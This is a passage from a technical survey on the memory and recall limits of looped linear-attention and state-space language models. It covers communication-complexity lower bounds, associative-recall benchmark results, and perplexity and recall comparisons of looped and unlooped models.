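| 1 × 16 | 4,352 | 565 | 4,249 |
| 8 × 64 | 532,480 | about 38,600 | 35 |
| 16 × 128 | 4,227,072 | about 256,000 | 5 |

With 16 heads of width 128, the bound rules out a single layer only when each permutation has more than about 256,000 items, which takes a text of about 512,000 tokens. A looped model that runs its 24 layers four times makes 96 passes. If its states were this large, the bound would rule it out only above about 18 million items.

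The bound is close to the best possible for this task. A state of 16 × 16 numbers can hold 256 entries of $\sigma$, one per number, if each token's key selects a row and its value fills a single column. A later token reads the row it needs, and its FFN picks out the right column. If a different group of 256 tokens writes in each pass, as in the sweep, 16 passes cover all 4,096 items. This assumes that the hidden vectors are wide enough and that the model stores 16-bit numbers exactly, which trained models may not do.

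The left side of the inequality is also how much memory the model has after reading $\sigma$. Its later outputs depend on $\sigma$ only through those $L$ states. Repeating a layer ten times therefore gives the same limit as one pass with a state ten times as large.

Ye and colleagues prove similar bounds for tasks that look easier. In one, the model reads a table of $n$ arbitrary values between 1 and $n$, then a question about a single entry. There are $n^n$ such tables, so the states must hold at least $n \log_2 n$ bits to distinguish them. For 4,096 entries, the smallest model in the table above needs at least 12 passes. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps as text before answering, does not change the bounds. The model writes those steps after reading the table, so they can only rearrange information already in the states.

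### Reading the text again

Computer scientists have long studied a similar trade-off for streaming algorithms, which read data in order with limited memory and may read it several times. A streaming algorithm keeps its memory between passes, so information from the end of the data can affect how it reads the beginning on the next pass. In the Alice and Bob game, this means Bob can reply to Alice.

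The standard example is the disjointness game, here with Alice's and Bob's sets drawn from $M$ possible items. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) has a short proof that a method that never fails needs at least $M$ bits of conversation. There are $2^M$ ways to give Alice a set $S$ and Bob its complement $S^c$, the items not in $S$, and the correct answer is always "disjoint". If two different pairs, $(S, S^c)$ and $(T, T^c)$, produced the same conversation, Alice holding $S$ and Bob holding $T^c$ would also produce it, since neither would notice any difference, and they would again answer "disjoint". The same goes for $T$ and $S^c$. But because $S$ and $T$ differ, at least one of these mixed pairs has an item in common, so "disjoint" would be wrong. All $2^M$ conversations must therefore be different, which takes at least $M$ bits.

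Alice and Bob can simulate an algorithm with $b$ bits of memory by sending $b$ bits from Alice to Bob in each pass and $b$ bits back before the next. *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026) uses this simulation, and the fact that randomness doesn't help by more than a constant factor, to show that $T$ passes need memory of order $M/T$. *Permutation patterns in streams* (2025) shows that algorithms that never fail need at least $M/(2T)$ bits when the data consists of one set followed by the other. With a million possible items and ten passes, that is 50,000 bits.

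Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, apply this to recurrent language models that receive the same prompt several times in a row. If the prompt contains sets $A$ and $B$ and appears $T$ times, the state needs a number of bits of order

$$\frac{\min(|A|, |B|)}{T}.$$

So the smaller set determines the minimum state size when the model reads the input more than once, whereas the first set determines it in a single reading, because the model must store that set before seeing the second. Arora and colleagues also show that a variant of the Based model can solve the task in two readings with a state proportional to the size of the smaller set. If $B$ is the smaller set and comes last, the model can store $B$ during the first reading and check each item of $A$ against it during the second.

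Repeating a causal block is much weaker than rereading in this respect. Suppose a list of 100,000 names is followed by one more name, and the model must determine whether that name is in the list. A model that reads the text twice needs to store only one name. In a looped model, information about the last name never reaches the tokens in the list, however many times the block repeats, so their states together must still hold enough information to answer for any name.

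Rereading doubles the number of tokens, and it helps only with questions that appear before the second reading begins. If questions arrive one at a time and each requires another reading of the list, answering $n$ questions about $n$ items again takes quadratic time.

### Chains of lookups

Some tasks need many passes even though they need very little memory. Suppose the input is a starting number $a$ between 1 and $N$, followed by the tables of $K$ functions, and the task is to compute $f_K(\cdots f_2(f_1(a)) \cdots)$. An ordinary program can solve this in one reading while storing a single number. It starts with $a$, looks it up in each table in turn, and replaces it with the result each time.

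One layer of linear attention can't work this way, because in a linear recurrence the token alone determines the matrix that multiplies the old state and the term added to it. To keep only the table entry that the stored number points to, the matrix and the added term would have to depend on that number. Only the next layer can arrange this, because by then the FFN has processed both the number and the table entry.

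Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, show that $K+1$ layers are enough to compose $K$ functions, with a state of just one number that has about $\log N$ bits. Here is their construction for $a = 2$ and two functions with the tables 3, 4, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 4, 3:

| Layer | Number it stores | Table entry it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, the starting number | 4, the second entry of the first table |
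| 2 | 4, the sum of what layer 1 let through | 3, the fourth entry of the second table |
| 3 | 3, the sum of what layer 2 let through | none, since 3 is the answer |

Each layer replaces the unneeded entries with zeros, so the next layer only has to add. A looped model could run the same procedure with shared weights if it used a pass counter to select the table for each pass.

With too few layers, the state must be large. Zubić and colleagues prove that an $L$-layer state-space model that composes $L+3$ functions needs

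$$d^2 p = \Omega\!\left(\frac{N}{L^3}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the state and $p$ is the number of bits in each. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The bound holds even if the model may be wrong a third of the time, and it covers looped models because it allows every layer to have any weights, including the same ones.

The proof gives each table to a different player. In each layer, a player can summarize a whole table's effect on the state as one matrix and one vector, which take $(d^2+d)p$ bits, and send this summary to the players who hold later tables. Each layer is then one round of messages. The game becomes a version of pointer chasing, in which two players hold one table each and must follow a path that alternates between them. If they have one round too few for the length of the path, they must exchange a number of bits on the order of $N$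 divided by that length.

This bound is weak for realistic models. With $d = 64$, $p = 16$, ten layers and the unknown constant set to 1, it applies only to tables with more than 65 million entries. It does show that no fixed number of passes through a fixed-size state can follow chains of every length once the table is large enough.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a related task called $k$-hop, in which each lookup determines the next, $k$ times in a row. It shows that a recurrent network needs at least $k$ layers or a width of order $N/k^6$ for this task, where $N$ is the length of the text. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) notes that this limit also applies to low-rank attention, and proves that a faster form of attention, which searches for keys close to the query, needs only about $\log k$ layers.

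This can work because precise lookups let each round after the first double the number of hops covered. After the first round, every position stores where one hop from it leads. In the second round, each position looks up the destination stored there, which is two hops from where it started. Later rounds cover four hops, eight and so on, so eleven rounds cover more than a thousand. A small state can't support this in general, because it would have to make every position's pointer available at once.

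Zubić and colleagues' lower bound covers only tables listed in a fixed order, and they do not extend it to every multi-step task. Their construction uses hand-designed update and readout functions, so they do not claim that gradient descent could find it, that a standard design such as Mamba could implement it, that it would tolerate rounding errors, or that it would run quickly on real hardware.

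They also prove that the timing of intermediate thoughts matters. The lower bound still holds if the model writes its thoughts after the input ends. If it can instead insert one thought after each input token, a single layer can compose any number of functions, because its output at one step can influence what it stores at the next. This doubles the number of steps, and the model may no longer be able to process all the tokens of a text in parallel.

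Parallel processing also leads to a more general limit. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that linear recurrent networks can solve only problems in a class called PNC¹, the problems that very shallow arithmetic circuits can solve. A model with a fixed number of added repetitions stays in this class, even if its numbers can have more digits as the text gets longer. Nobody has proved that PNC¹ is smaller than the class of problems solvable with about $\log n$ bits of memory. If it is, these models can't solve some versions of graph connectivity unless the number of repetitions grows with the input.

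### Adding up the cost

Linear attention takes about $2d^2$ multiply-and-add operations per token for each head, so the mixers' work per token is proportional to $L \cdot H \cdot d^2$. The permutation bound sets a minimum for almost exactly this quantity. If a task involves all $n$ items, the mixers therefore have to do work proportional to at least $n$ for each token, and to $n^2$ for the whole text. Designers can choose between more passes and larger states, but both choices lead to the same growth. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the options are:

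| Design | State per pass | Passes | Time for the text | Memory while generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | $n$ | 1 | $n^2$ | $n$ |
| Linear attention, large state | $n$ | 1 | $n^2$ | $n$ |
| Linear attention, many passes | fixed | $n$ | $n^2$ | $n$ |
| Linear attention, fixed passes | fixed | fixed | $n$ | fixed |

Only the last design keeps the savings of linear attention, but with a fixed number of passes and a fixed state size, it can handle only a limited number of items. That limit may be high, as the 18 million items above suggest.

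Quadratic growth doesn't settle which design is cheaper for a given text, because repeating a block also repeats its FFN and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. In a block with the dimensions of the original Transformer (vectors of width 512, eight heads of width 64 and an FFN that expands to 2,048), these parts take about 3.1 million operations per token. The linear mixer adds only about 66,000. Full attention adds about 512 operations per token for every token in the text, if the code skips the masked pairs. For the price of one block with full attention, a model could run the linear block this many times:

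| Length of text | Repetitions for the same price |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 2.6 |
| 100,000 tokens | 17 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 160 |

Each extra repetition takes about as much compute as scoring 6,300 more tokens with full attention, so it is worthwhile only if it covers more than 6,300 tokens. The packed lookup for permutations would meet this threshold, since eight heads of width 64 have room for 32,768 entries in each pass. In a sweep that compares whole words, one read through eight heads returns only 32 words if each word takes 16 numbers, so the sweep takes about 200 times as much compute as full attention.

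With a fixed number of repetitions, the largest saving over full attention comes when the model generates text. In linear attention, each repetition has to keep its own state from one token to the next, because the states contain different information, so four repetitions need four times the memory of one. But full attention also needs a separate cache of keys and values for each repetition, and that cache grows with the text. For a head of width 64, the cache holds 128 numbers per token, while the linear attention state holds 4,096 in total. After 32,000 tokens, linear attention uses 1,000 times less memory, whether the model makes one repetition or four.

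Deng and colleagues tested models with four repetitions on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The looped model with full attention lost more than half its generation speed between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens of context, while looped Gated DeltaNet stayed at the same speed. At 32,000 tokens, looped Gated DeltaNet was about three times as fast as the full-attention model. When the models processed eight texts at once, the full-attention model ran out of memory at around 8,000 tokens, while looped Gated DeltaNet reached 32,000.

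This advantage disappears if the number of passes grows with the text, as in the sweep, because every new token has to go through all the passes and the model has to keep the states from every pass.

### Loops that keep only a few slots

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loops by what they keep from one repetition to the next. A sequence-state loop keeps one vector per token, which takes $ndp$ bits for $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each. A compressed loop keeps only $s$ vectors, called slots, however long the text is, which takes $sdp$ bits. In every repetition, the slots attend to the original input, which never changes.

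Zhang proves that an ordinary computer can simulate a compressed loop with $T$ repetitions using working memory of order

$$s\,d\,p + \log n + \log T.$$

The computer stores the slots, rereads the input to compute their new values, and then overwrites the old ones. The other two terms account for the memory needed to track its place in the input and count the repetitions. Going from a thousand repetitions to a million makes the repetition counter only ten bits longer. So running a compressed loop for longer gives it much more computing time but almost no additional memory.

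Chain-of-thought gains memory as it runs, because later steps can use every word the model has written. Zhang uses this to derive a separation between chain-of-thought and compressed loops, under the standard but unproved assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more memory than any fixed power of $\log n$. If it holds, compressed loops whose slots stay within a fixed power of $\log n$ cannot solve P-complete problems, such as computing the output of a large logic circuit. Chain-of-thought can solve these problems in a polynomial number of written steps. The separation does not apply to sequence-state loops, whose memory grows with the input.

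A looped full-attention model is a sequence-state loop. Looped linear attention also carries a vector for every token from each repetition to the next, but if it is causal, a computer can take one token through all the passes before starting on the next, so it has to store only the $L$ states. Zubić and colleagues use a similar simulation for state-space models. With a fixed number of passes, looped linear attention is therefore subject to the same kind of memory limit as a compressed loop.

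It is even more restricted in one way, because it can't return to the original input. A compressed loop with a single slot can in principle follow a chain of any length by looking up one link per repetition. Writing out steps also helps a linear-attention model less, because the model can reread them only through its states.

Zhang tested compressed loops on pointer chasing. Each input had 16 cells, and every cell pointed to a cell. The model received $k$ starting cells and had to report where each chain ended after four hops. All the models made 16 repetitions and had vectors of width 64. An answer counted as correct only if all $k$ endpoints were right. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs, with a sequence-state loop for comparison:

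| Chains | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Vector for every cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Accuracy was low in every run with fewer slots than chains. With two or four chains, an equal number of slots gave nearly perfect accuracy. But with eight chains, eight slots failed in all ten runs, and accuracy with 16 slots ranged from 0.11 to 0.99. Zhang attributes failures of this kind to training, which doesn't always find a way to use the available slots.

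The low accuracies are not direct evidence for the space bound either. It takes four bits to identify one of 16 cells, so the positions of all eight chains fit in 32 bits, and a single slot has 64 numbers. Zhang therefore treats the number of slots as the number of separate registers, rather than as a limit on how many bits the model can store. The models seem to have learned to use one slot per chain, even though one slot had room for all of them. Since every run used 16 repetitions, the experiment also can't show whether more repetitions would have made up for missing slots.

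## Do trained models show the limit?

An impossibility proof covers every choice of weights, but training finds only one, so a trained model can fail either because its state is too small for the task or because training didn't find weights that use the state well. Most of the relevant experiments measure associative recall, the task of returning the value stored earlier with a given key. They show a limit that rises with the size of the state, but also many failures well below that limit.

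### How the recall test works

*Zoology*, by Arora and colleagues, describes a task called multi-query associative recall (MQAR). Whenever the token at position $i$ has appeared at an earlier position $j$, the model must output the token at position $j+1$. In one example, the input lists five pairs, A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, and then repeats the keys (the letters) in a different order, A C F E B. The correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The pairs are random in every example, so the model can't memorize them during training.

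An earlier version of the test had a single query at the end and fewer than 50 different tokens. Gated convolutions solved it almost perfectly but predicted real text worse than attention did. Predicting real text requires several lookups at varying positions, with a vocabulary larger than the model's width. MQAR imitates these conditions, usually with 8,192 different tokens.

Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang explain in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* that full attention needs two layers for the task. The first layer copies each key one place to the right, so the vector at the 4 also contains its key, A. In the second layer, attention from the later A finds the position containing that copied key and retrieves the 4. Many linear-attention models include a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. This convolution does the copying, so one layer is enough.

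This detail can distort comparisons between mixers. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that a single layer of full attention scored 2% on MQAR, but 99% with a short convolution on its keys or values. Without the convolution, the layer already had enough memory and lacked only a way to shift its keys or values by one position.

### The gap in real text

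For *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large public collection of text. To find the predictions that require recall, they looked for pairs of consecutive tokens that occurred earlier in the same text but rarely in the training data. If a text mentions the lyricist Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" counts, because the model can look up what followed "Tim" the first time.

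Only 6.4% of tokens met this condition, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. A Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a perplexity of 5.00 on these tokens, compared with 2.16 for a comparable attention model. On the other tokens, Hyena did slightly better, with 12.28 against 12.45. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters was worse at recall than an attention model with 70 million.

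Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution model, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. This closed 85% of the recall gap, while attention at random positions closed none of it.

The 82% figure does not apply to current linear attention, which isn't limited to fixed distances as the convolutions were. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters that differed only in the mixer, using 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. By nearly the same rule, only 1.7% of tokens required recall, because the text and the tokenization were different.

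On these recall tokens, the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) was 0.12 to 0.22 higher for four kinds of linear attention than for full attention. On the other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and 0.04. For DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without decay, recall tokens account for only about 7% of the total difference. Overall, Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest of the four, predicted the text slightly better than full attention.

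Models with similar average loss can still differ greatly on practical tasks. In the Based paper, Arora and colleagues compared Based, the model with a Taylor feature map and a 64-token window, with a Transformer at 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity on recall tokens was 1.87 for Based and 1.74 for the Transformer. But when extracting facts from US Food and Drug Administration documents, Based got 24% right and the Transformer 73%.

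### More state, more recall

In the Based experiments, Arora and colleagues also varied the size of the state. They trained several kinds of mixers on MQAR with up to 64 pairs and tested them with up to 256. For each kind of mixer, a larger state almost always gave better recall, although recall could differ widely between different kinds with states of the same size.

Language models showed the same trend. As the number of features rose from 45 to 153, 325 and 561, perplexity on recall tokens fell from 2.18 to 2.07, 2.02 and 2.00. Full attention scored 1.87, so a state twelve times larger closed a little over half of the gap between the smallest model and full attention. But without its window and short convolutions, the 325-feature model scored 2.29, worse than the 45-feature model with both.

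Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the ceiling more precisely by training small models only on MQAR. A model with four heads of width 16 has a state of 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 numbers. As they presented more pairs, the count of pairs it returned correctly leveled off at about 32. States of 256 and 4,096 numbers gave nearly the same ratio, one pair for every 32 numbers, for both plain linear attention and DeltaNet.

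The shape of the model mattered much less. With the state size held constant, most versions of plain linear attention stayed close to the same ratio as the number of heads varied from 1 to 16 and the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million. With four times as many words in the vocabulary, the model needed 36 numbers per pair.

A rough calculation shows why recall should grow in proportion to the state. Suppose $N$ pairs have random keys and each value is a random list of +1s and −1s. A model with $h$ heads of width $d$ reads back the right value plus interference from the other pairs, then scores every word in the vocabulary against what it has read. The right word scores about $hd$, and the interference adds a random error of about $\sqrt{hN}$ to each word's score. With $S = hd^2$ for the size of the state, the ratio is

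$$\frac{hd}{\sqrt{hN}} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}.$$

With 32 numbers per pair, the right word's score is about 5.7 times the typical error. The highest score among 4,096 wrong words is usually about 3.5 times the typical error, so the right word nearly always scores highest. With four times as many wrong words, their highest score rises only to about 3.9 times the typical error, so a larger vocabulary makes little difference.

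The same calculation explains how a head can return more pairs than its keys have dimensions. The vector it reads back is never exactly right, but it only has to be closer to the right word than to any other.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested whether the ratio holds at the size of a real language model. One layer of their 340-million-parameter models has eight heads of width 128, so by that ratio its state of 131,072 numbers should hold about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of this size on up to 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet returned 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs and plain linear attention returned 3,018.

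This ceiling comes from interference rather than a shortage of bits, because each pair uses 512 bits (32 numbers of 16 bits each) to store a 12-bit value.

### Failures that a small state doesn't explain

Zhang ran a similar test on models with four blocks of gated linear attention, which is linear attention with decay. The size of the state is proportional to the state dimension in the top row of the table. Each entry is the average accuracy over five training runs with different random seeds:

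| Pairs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Full attention scored at least 0.999 for every number of pairs tested. Gated models first reached 0.9 at a median state dimension of 8 for 8 pairs, 32 for 16 pairs and 64 for 24 pairs.

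More state helps, but capacity alone can't explain these numbers. Three times as many pairs needed eight times as much state, whereas Lindqvist and Orvieto's ratio predicts three times as much. With 16 pairs and a state dimension of 16, the five runs scored from 0.35 to 0.92, although their states were all the same size. Zhang's models were also trained on far fewer examples, about 770,000 against 12.8 million, and with only one learning rate.

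Plain linear attention did worse, scoring 0.98 with 8 pairs but only 0.11 with 16 and 0.09 with 24, even at its best state dimension. With 16 pairs, picking one of the values in the text at random would score 0.06. If the state had been too small, enlarging it should have helped, but the best results came at state dimensions of 8 and 16, not 128. Lindqvist and Orvieto found plain linear attention to be one of the two best linear mixers on MQAR, so Zhang's low scores most likely reflect a failure to learn.

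The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can alone decide the outcome. Okpekpe and Orvieto studied this with more than 3,000 training runs. They tested six main mixers at widths from 64 to 2,048, with one or two layers, on texts ranging from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs. For each combination, they tried a finer set of learning rates than *Zoology* had used, repeated the runs with three random seeds, and reported the best rate.

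Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, scored near zero for most learning rates and almost perfectly for a few, so a coarser search could miss the few that worked. After tuning, Mamba solved the task at widths far smaller than the length of the text, which earlier work had suggested it couldn't do. Two-layer full attention worked over a wide range of learning rates.

Even after tuning, Hyena still lagged at small widths, and with one layer it needed a width greater than the length of the text. Mamba works only within a narrow range of learning rates, which is a practical problem because thousands of trial runs would be too expensive for a large language model. DeltaNet was as robust as full attention. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect this is because DeltaNet lacks the decay that, in Mamba, also weakens the training signal from distant tokens.

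Recurrent models also gained more from width than from depth. When Okpekpe and Orvieto trained Mamba to copy text, they got these results:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

A Mamba layer's state grows in proportion to its width, so the 24-layer model had about 45% more total state than the wide model, yet it copied far less. This bears on whether extra passes can replace a larger state. The bounds for several layers depend on their total state, but a trained model may not learn to divide the information among them. However, these models stack different layers rather than repeating one block, and the table covers only three models.

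Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that Transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. MQAR with 64 pairs is too easy to test this claim. At 13 bits per token, the values take only 832 bits in all, too few for the counting bounds to matter.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found a clear case of a learning failure. They trained single layers, each with a state of 131,072 numbers, to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention got 91% right and DeltaNet 90%, but Kimi Delta Attention got only 49%. For 44% of the key's entries, it had learned to discard more than half of the stored content at every token. Gated DeltaNet, which has a single decay rate per head, scored 88% and had learned to forget almost nothing. Kimi Delta Attention could have done the same by setting all its rates close to 1.

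### What language models leave unused

Ordinary training on text uses even less of the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained language models the same passage twice in a row and measured how often the models correctly predicted the next token of the second copy, given the correct preceding tokens. For a 2,048-token passage, full attention was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, almost the same as when it had never seen the passage. Yet a single layer of the same size can learn to copy thousands of random tokens.

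After further training on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. With still longer passages in training, it reached 98% at 16,384. Its state was no larger than before, so the original failure was not caused by limited state capacity. But after the first round of copy training, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token when there was no earlier passage to copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

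One likely reason is that ordinary text gives a model little practice at recall, which only 1.7% of tokens call for. For the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore copied sentences to later places in the same text, aiming for about 10% of the tokens. They also gave up to five times the usual weight to tokens that were much easier to predict with a long context than with a short one.

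The table gives the loss on recall tokens whose earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, minus the loss of full attention with standard training:

| Mixer | Standard training | Recall training | Gap to full attention with recall training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0 | −0.37 | 0 |
| DeltaNet | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Gated linear attention | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
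| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.33 | −0.15 | 0.22 |

After recall training, all four linear mixers overtook full attention that had standard training. But recall training also improves full attention, and when both had it, the gap shrank by only about a third. Recall training also raised the linear mixers' perplexity on two general language benchmarks by an average of 2.0.

Limited storage is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because the texts were only 4,096 tokens long and DeltaNet can learn to copy that many tokens almost perfectly. The gap may exist because precise lookups are hard to learn alongside everything else that helps predict text.

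### Why recall is easier than comparing every pair

MQAR involves pairs of tokens, since a query has to match the right key. The results also extend to some tasks that look different. In Match2 with a modulus of 10, for example, a model that reads a 3 can look up whether a 7 has occurred.

But MQAR measures how many items a state can keep apart, not how many comparisons a mixer can make. With 32 key-value pairs, 10 queries involve 320 combinations of a query and a key, and 1,000 queries involve 32,000. The state doesn't need to be larger for 1,000 queries, because it stores the same 32 pairs.

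An ordinary program doesn't need to compare every pair of tokens, but Arora and colleagues point out in *Zoology* that a model imitating such a program step by step would need about as many layers as there are tokens. They also give a parallel version for gated convolutions, whose number of layers grows only as a power of the logarithm of the sequence length.

A lookup works because the query determines which key to search for. Finding the least similar pair of documents offers no such key, since very many different documents could have nothing in common with the current one. Adding up the similarity scores doesn't identify the pair either, because different scores can have the same total. A document that shares 0 keywords with one earlier document and 4 with another has a total of 4, as does a document that shares 2 with each. None of these recall experiments tests this kind of task, so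 even a perfect score on MQAR would not show that a model can solve one.

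## What happens when linear-attention blocks are actually repeated?

In 2026 several groups trained looped models with linear attention or state-space mixers. These models predicted text better than unlooped models with the same number of weights, and were much better at puzzles that take many steps. Looping did little to improve recall, and it helped full-attention models at least as much.

### Predicting text

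Deng and colleagues trained models with about 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each looped model ran its whole stack of layers four times. These are the perplexities of the models with a single kind of linear-time mixer, with full attention for comparison:

| Model | 0.6 billion | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, one pass through the layers | 13.14 | 10.65 |
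| Full attention, looped | 11.92 | 9.87 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, looped | 12.13 | 9.68 |
| Gated DeltaNet, looped | 12.06 | 9.75 |
| Mamba-2, looped | 12.78 | 10.30 |
| Sliding window, looped | 12.87 | 10.42 |
| DeltaNet, looped | 14.16 | – |
| HGRN2, looped | 14.59 | – |
| RetNet, looped | training diverged | – |

At the larger size, looped Gated DeltaNet and looped full attention are about equal, and the data don't settle which is ahead. One table in the paper gives looped Gated DeltaNet a perplexity of 9.75 and an average of 59.9 on eight benchmarks, both slightly better than looped full attention. Another table, for the same size, training data and number of repetitions, gives it 10.02 and 58.4, both slightly worse. Looped full attention averages 59.3 on the benchmarks in both tables.

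This comparison doesn't show how much looping helped Gated DeltaNet, because it doesn't include an unlooped Gated DeltaNet. The two mixers may have performed equally well without looping. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports perplexities of 10.45 for Gated DeltaNet and 10.51 for full attention in unlooped models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text from the same collection.

The comparison with unlooped full attention also favors the looped models, which have the same number of parameters but use about four times the computation because their layers run four times. Deng and colleagues did not train an unlooped model with four times as many layers.

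Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, made that comparison for smaller models, with either Mamba-2 or full attention as the mixer. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens:

| Layers × repetitions | Layer applications | Perplexity, Mamba-2 | Perplexity, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 21.96 | 21.48 |
| 6 × 4 | 24 | 19.98 | 19.75 |
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 18.66 | 18.53 |
| 12 × 2 | 24 | 18.21 | 18.06 |
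| 24 × 1 | 24 | 16.15 | 16.40 |

Looping helps when the number of weights is fixed, but it uses computation inefficiently. Twelve different layers perform better than six layers repeated four times, while using half the computation. With 24 different layers, the advantage is much larger.

Looping also helps Mamba-2 about as much as it helps full attention. In both columns of the table, repeating six layers four times closes 34% of the gap to 24 different layers. In larger models with 24 layers, four repetitions lowered perplexity by 7.1% for Mamba-2 and 7.6% for full attention. Mamba-2 should have gained more than full attention if the extra passes supplied comparisons it had missed, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a deeper network rather than from repairing something specific to linear-time mixers. Average perplexity is an insensitive test of this, though, because few tokens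 in ordinary text depend on recall.

### Keeping the loop stable

A looped model applies the same weights repeatedly, and each pass adds to the hidden vectors, so small problems can compound. In Deng and colleagues' looped full-attention model, the hidden vectors had grown about twentyfold by the end of the fourth repetition.

Training stability depended heavily on the choice of linear mixer. RetNet, whose state decays at a fixed rate, had persistently large gradients (which determine how training changes the weights), and its training diverged. DeltaNet and Mamba-2 had occasional spikes. Gated DeltaNet trained more smoothly than any other pure mixer in that comparison, including full attention.

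Deng and colleagues attribute Gated DeltaNet's performance to its gate, which lets the state forget old content, and its delta rule, which limits how much each write can change the state. They think the gate matters more, since Mamba-2, which has only the gate, did better than DeltaNet, which has only the delta rule. But HGRN2 also has an input-dependent gate, and it did worst of the models that finished training. Both HGRN2 and DeltaNet did worse than the unlooped Transformer, despite using several times as much computation.

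Forgetting keeps the loop stable, but the sweep needs stored entries to last until the end of the text. A model can learn to keep its gates open, though ordinary text may provide little training signal for this.

### Recall from real documents

Deng and colleagues tested recall on six sets of questions whose answers appear in a text of up to 2,048 tokens. Two of the sets ask for facts from web pages and US Food and Drug Administration documents. The other four are standard question-answering benchmarks. Averaging their six scores gives:

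| Mixer | One pass | Four repetitions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 35.8 | 37.5 | 1.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 1.7 |

Looping Gated DeltaNet closes about a sixth of its gap to unlooped full attention. If full attention is also repeated four times, the gap grows slightly, from 10.8 points to 11.5. On the Food and Drug Administration documents, looped Gated DeltaNet scored 30.6, up from 28.3 without looping, while unlooped full attention scored 58.4.

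Even the gain of 1.7 points is uncertain. Deng and colleagues give 45 scores for unlooped models, on these six tasks and on tests with longer texts, and all 45 are identical to scores in *Mamba-3*. The baselines therefore appear to be that paper's 1.5-billion-parameter models, while the looped models have about 1.3 billion parameters. Separate groups trained the two sets of models, and differences in training could easily raise or lower the gain by a point or two.

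In the longer-text tests, a model must recall a short fact hidden in a large amount of irrelevant text. In the hardest version, Gated DeltaNet found the fact in 68.4% of 2,048-token texts without looping and 71.0% with it. At 4,096 tokens, the scores were 34.2% and 35.8%. Full attention scored zero at 4,096 tokens with or without looping. *Mamba-3* suggests that full attention's position codes, which do not carry over well to texts longer than those in training, may be responsible.

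The small gain from four repetitions is unsurprising. They give a model four times as many states, but ordinary training leaves much of even a single state unused, and next-token prediction doesn't directly reward dividing information among the repetitions.

### Puzzles that take many steps

Looping had much larger effects on artificial tasks in which each step depends on the one before. One of Deng and colleagues' tasks also requires recall. The input, which looks like a short computer program, lists an array of bits, gives five variables different positions in that array, and then repeatedly swaps the values of two variables. After every swap, the model must report the bit at the position that variable $a$ now holds.

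For example, suppose the array is 0, 1, 1, 0, with positions numbered from 0, and $a$ is 1 and $c$ is 3. The bit at position $a$ is 1. After the program swaps $a$ and $c$, $a$ is 3 and the correct answer is 0. The model has to track the swaps and remember the array.

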